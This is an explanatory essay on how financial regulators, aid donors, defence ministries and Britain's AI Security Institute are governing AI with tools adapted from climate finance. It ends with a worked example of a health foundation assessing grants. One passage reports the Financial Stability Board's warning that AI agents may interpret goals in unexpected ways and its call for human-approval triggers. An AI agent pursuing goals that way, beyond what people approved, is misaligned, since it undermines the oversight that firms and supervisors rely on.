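The financial sector is acting early on AI with tools it first built for climate risk, much as American insurers helped write the 1897 electrical wiring code because they paid for fire damage. Aid agencies and armed forces have mostly used other approaches, and Britain has set up a technical body closer to the nuclear precedent.

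### Advice from the builders of climate finance

In March 2026 Dan Firger's firm, Great Circle Capital Advisors, published the white paper "From Carbon to Code" with the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor. Firger says in ImpactAlpha that the paper draws on dozens of interviews with people who built the climate disclosure task force, Climate Action 100+ and GFANZ. He thinks climate finance succeeded because financial regulators sponsored it, campaigners described climate simply as a business issue, and the market had about ten years to get used to the new tools. He blames its failures on mission creep and on overlapping initiatives that confused investors.

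He advises investors to argue from financial materiality and to work through financial regulators instead of technology ministries. He also advises them to start now with "good enough" definitions instead of waiting for an AI version of the task force. This is in tension with his account of climate finance, since he counts its slow introduction as a strength but wants AI tools introduced much faster.

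Both publishers would gain if investors took the advice. Firger sells consulting on responsible technology. The Omidyar Network coordinated a $7.5 million investment in the AI company Anthropic in 2024. According to ImpactAlpha's *Shaping the algorithm*, the network is now seeking other investors for a fund that would back AI infrastructure and safety companies. The interviewees also had reason to think well of schemes they had built.

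The non-profit Partnership on AI is developing a disclosure standard modelled on the climate task force's, ImpactAlpha reports. *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Canadian shareholder group SHARE, bases its case on materiality, as Firger recommends. But Abrams, who leads work on social issues at the investor network PRI, suggests that investors also ask companies about human rights, effects on workers, and energy and water use. These questions may be reasonable, but they would put AI back under the ESG label that Republican states have spent five years attacking. Relying on materiality might not help much either, since it did not save the American bank regulators' climate principles.

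### Company filings and SEC examiners

Most large American companies now report AI as a risk. The Conference Board, a business research group, found in *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500* (2025) that 72% of companies in the index reported a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. This rise is even faster than the rise in World Bank projects claiming adaptation finance. It is also as hard to interpret, because a lawyer can quickly add a paragraph about AI that may protect the company if an investor later sues.

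The SEC's examiners, who inspect investment advisers, brokers and similar firms, check some claims about AI more closely. Firger says the SEC's priorities for 2026 raised AI from "emerging fintech" to a core area of operational risk, though the law firm Debevoise's *2026 SEC Division of Examinations Priorities* (2026) still lists it among emerging areas. The 2027 priorities, published in October 2026, still cover AI but call it "super intelligence". According to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026), examiners will assess whether firms describe their use of AI accurately, whether their controls match what they told investors, and whether their algorithms give advice that suits each client.

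These checks rest on duties that firms already had. In March 2024 the SEC fined an adviser called Delphia $225,000 for falsely claiming that it used clients' data and AI to choose investments, and it needed no special AI rule to do so. Proskauer's *A “Super Intelligent” SEC Examination?* (2026) recounts that the SEC proposed such a rule in 2023, on "predictive data analytics", which was so broad that it covered some spreadsheets, and withdrew it in 2025.

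The record supports Firger's advice to use financial regulators, since the same SEC leadership that calls the climate disclosure rule an overreach has kept AI on its examiners' list. But this route covers little. The examiner's job is to protect an adviser's clients, so an adviser who accurately described an AI system could pass an examination even if the system put thousands of analysts out of work.

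### The Financial Stability Board's twelve practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which set up the climate task force, published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) in June and a final version on 15 October. Four of its 12 practices concern how boards and managers oversee AI, and the rest concern how firms choose, test and supervise each system. The FSB presents them as a set of options, not an international standard, but Skadden expects them to influence supervisors (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). Governments made the climate task force's voluntary recommendations compulsory, and the banks' global trade association, GFMA (2026), has asked the FSB not to let the AI practices become prescriptive.

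The most concrete tool is an inventory. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants would record what the system may and may not decide, who supplied it, how serious an error would be, how it performed in tests and who is responsible for it. Staff who did not develop the system then check it. Unlike a climate label, which is attached to a sum of money, an inventory entry links a decision to a person, so an auditor has someone to question. Some large banks keep these records in dedicated software, while others with less AI still use spreadsheets. Even the banks that track their progress closely told the board that they struggle to find good measures of AI's value to them.

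The final version is stricter about AI agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report, says firms should now set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. The board also dropped its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways. Unlike climate supervisors, who never had to warn banks about financing too little coal, the board also tells firms to consider the risks of not adopting AI, such as missing fraud that better software would catch.

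The practices cover how a firm uses AI, not what it has lent to the AI industry. A bank could keep a perfect inventory and still lose heavily on loans to a company that builds data centres. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, complained that the draft left out the high valuations of AI companies and their spending on construction. The board later warned, at its November meeting, that borrowers might default if AI earned less than they expected, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026). This resembles Carney's worry that investors would revalue fossil fuel companies all at once, but here the danger comes from investors' hopes for a technology rather than from a policy against one.

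The Basel Committee, whose standards bind banks more firmly once governments adopt them, has been more cautious. Its May 2024 report on digital finance discussed AI but added no requirements.

### Aid agencies and armed forces

Aid donors built their climate work on labels and targets, but have shown little public sign of doing the same for AI. The OECD has markers for climate, gender, disability, nutrition and disaster risk, but in 2025 it had none for AI. Donors have mostly set up separate AI programmes instead. Germany's development agency has run FAIR Forward since 2019. In November 2023 Britain, Canada, the Gates Foundation and others announced £80 million for AI in development. Beasley reported that year that the Gates Foundation was offering $100,000 grants for projects to make AI useful to people in poorer countries.

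Donors do not report a total for AI-related aid, so they have no reason to inflate one. But an official who runs a farming or nursing programme also has no occasion to ask whether AI has changed the programme. Programmes attached to one agency can also end when that agency closes. The US Agency for International Development published an AI action plan in 2022 and a guide to AI in development in 2024, and the Trump administration closed the agency in 2025.

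Defence ministries have gone further in making particular people responsible. In Joint Service Publication 936, issued in November 2024, the British Ministry of Defence told its main organisations, including the Army, Navy and Air Force, to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. The Pentagon created a central Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, a group of top officials had to approve certain weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary could waive this for urgent military need.

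Unlike the Pentagon's climate instruction to its bases, the required approval could stop a project. But the requirement came from an internal directive, which a later secretary can rewrite. The requirement worked for a narrow list of weapons, though requiring similar approval for all software that contains AI would bring the department to a halt.

U.S. agencies have kept the practice of naming someone responsible for AI through one change of administration. President Biden's budget office told civilian agencies in March 2024 to appoint chief AI officers. Trump's budget office replaced that memo a year later with one that put much more emphasis on adopting AI quickly, but it kept the officers. The officers mainly oversee their agency's own use of AI, though, so a housing department can have an excellent one and still not study how AI will affect rents.

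### A laboratory inside government

Britain's AI Security Institute follows the nuclear pattern more closely. The government gave a new taskforce £100 million in April 2023 and turned it into the institute that November. The institute hired researchers from universities and AI companies, and by late 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models. It continued after the governing party changed in 2024, with a new name and more emphasis on security.

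The institute is more like the early RAND Corporation than the Atomic Energy Commission. It has knowledge that ministries lack but cannot forbid anything. It depends on AI companies for access, as RAND depended on the Air Force for classified information, so a company that disliked its findings could make the next test harder to arrange.

Financial regulators have built smaller versions for their own field. According to the Financial Stability Board, Hong Kong's monetary authority has given banks computing power and supervisors' advice since 2024 so that they can try out generative AI safely. Singapore's monetary authority brought banks and technology companies together in 2023, and the group published risk management tools in March 2026.

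Specialists of this kind can tell a health ministry whether a model might help someone make a weapon, but someone in the health field has to work out whether the ministry should train more nurses.

### A health funder's choice

Suppose a health foundation is about to approve $20 million in grants: $8 million for training rural nurses, $6 million for mosquito nets, $4 million for tuberculosis screening that uses software to read X-rays, and $2 million for a telephone advice line that uses a chatbot. The director wants staff to take AI into account and is deciding whether to ask them for a label or a written answer.

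If the foundation uses a label, officers mark each grant as mainly, partly or not "AI-relevant", and the foundation counts 100%, 40% or none of the money, as many climate donors do. The screening and the advice line count in full, and the nets don't count. If the officer in charge of nurse training thinks AI is partly relevant to it, the foundation reports $9.2 million, or 46% of its spending. If not, it reports $6 million, or 30%, though it makes the same grants either way. The climate record suggests that the reported share would rise each year, and faster if the director set a target for it.

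The alternative is to require the officer to state in writing, before the board votes on a grant, whether AI changes the expected result, by how much, and what the foundation should do differently. One named person signs the answer. The nurse training, for example, costs $2,000 a nurse. If each trained nurse treats 100 more patients correctly every year for five years, the cost is $4 per patient. But software might let untrained nurses do as well after two years, in which case the training would help only 200 patients per nurse, at $10 each.

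The officer does not know whether this will happen. If p is the probability, then

expected cost per patient = 2,000 / (500 − 300p)

If the foundation will pay up to $6 per patient, the grant is worth making as long as p is below about 56%. The officer could also suggest paying for the first two years and deciding again.

AI could just as easily make the training more valuable. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a Nairobi clinic chain, reported that clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without one. The clinicians were already trained, so the software added to their skills rather than replacing them. If a similar tool let each trained nurse help 600 patients over the five years instead of 500, the cost per patient would fall to $3.33. OpenAI supplies the assistant's model, so the officer should look for an independent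 trial before relying on that figure.

Staff can complete written answers and carry on as before, as American agencies may do with environmental studies. The World Bank's carbon price at most justified components of projects, so the foundation's written answers will probably lead to more changed training modules than cancelled grants. Still, in the review by Runhaar and colleagues, procedures of this kind coincided with action more often than other tools did, though the numbers were small.

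Naming one person avoids the confusion over responsibility that weakened Sweden's environmental objectives. But British banks named managers for climate risk and mostly set no limits on it, so the person who signs also needs the power to hold back a grant and paid time to think about it. If an answer takes two days, a foundation that makes 40 grants a year needs 80 working days, more than a third of one person's year. It could ask for a full answer only on its larger grants and accept one line for the rest. For a grant that buys mosquito nets, "no change" may be the right answer.

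A bigger problem for the "AI-relevant" label is that AI has no equivalent to tonnes of emissions. Kenny could compare the World Bank's climate money with the emissions the Bank expected to cut, but nobody could make that comparison for $9.2 million of "AI-relevant" grants.

The written answer can use a health measure, such as cost per patient. Two years later, the named person can check whether the software reached the clinics and how many patients the nurses treated, and the foundation can see whose forecasts were accurate. The foundation cannot add its answers to those of an education funder, which would measure its grants in reading scores. Cost per patient also leaves out harm outside the clinic, such as the chatbot's supplier leaking callers' medical records, so the form needs a separate question about that.
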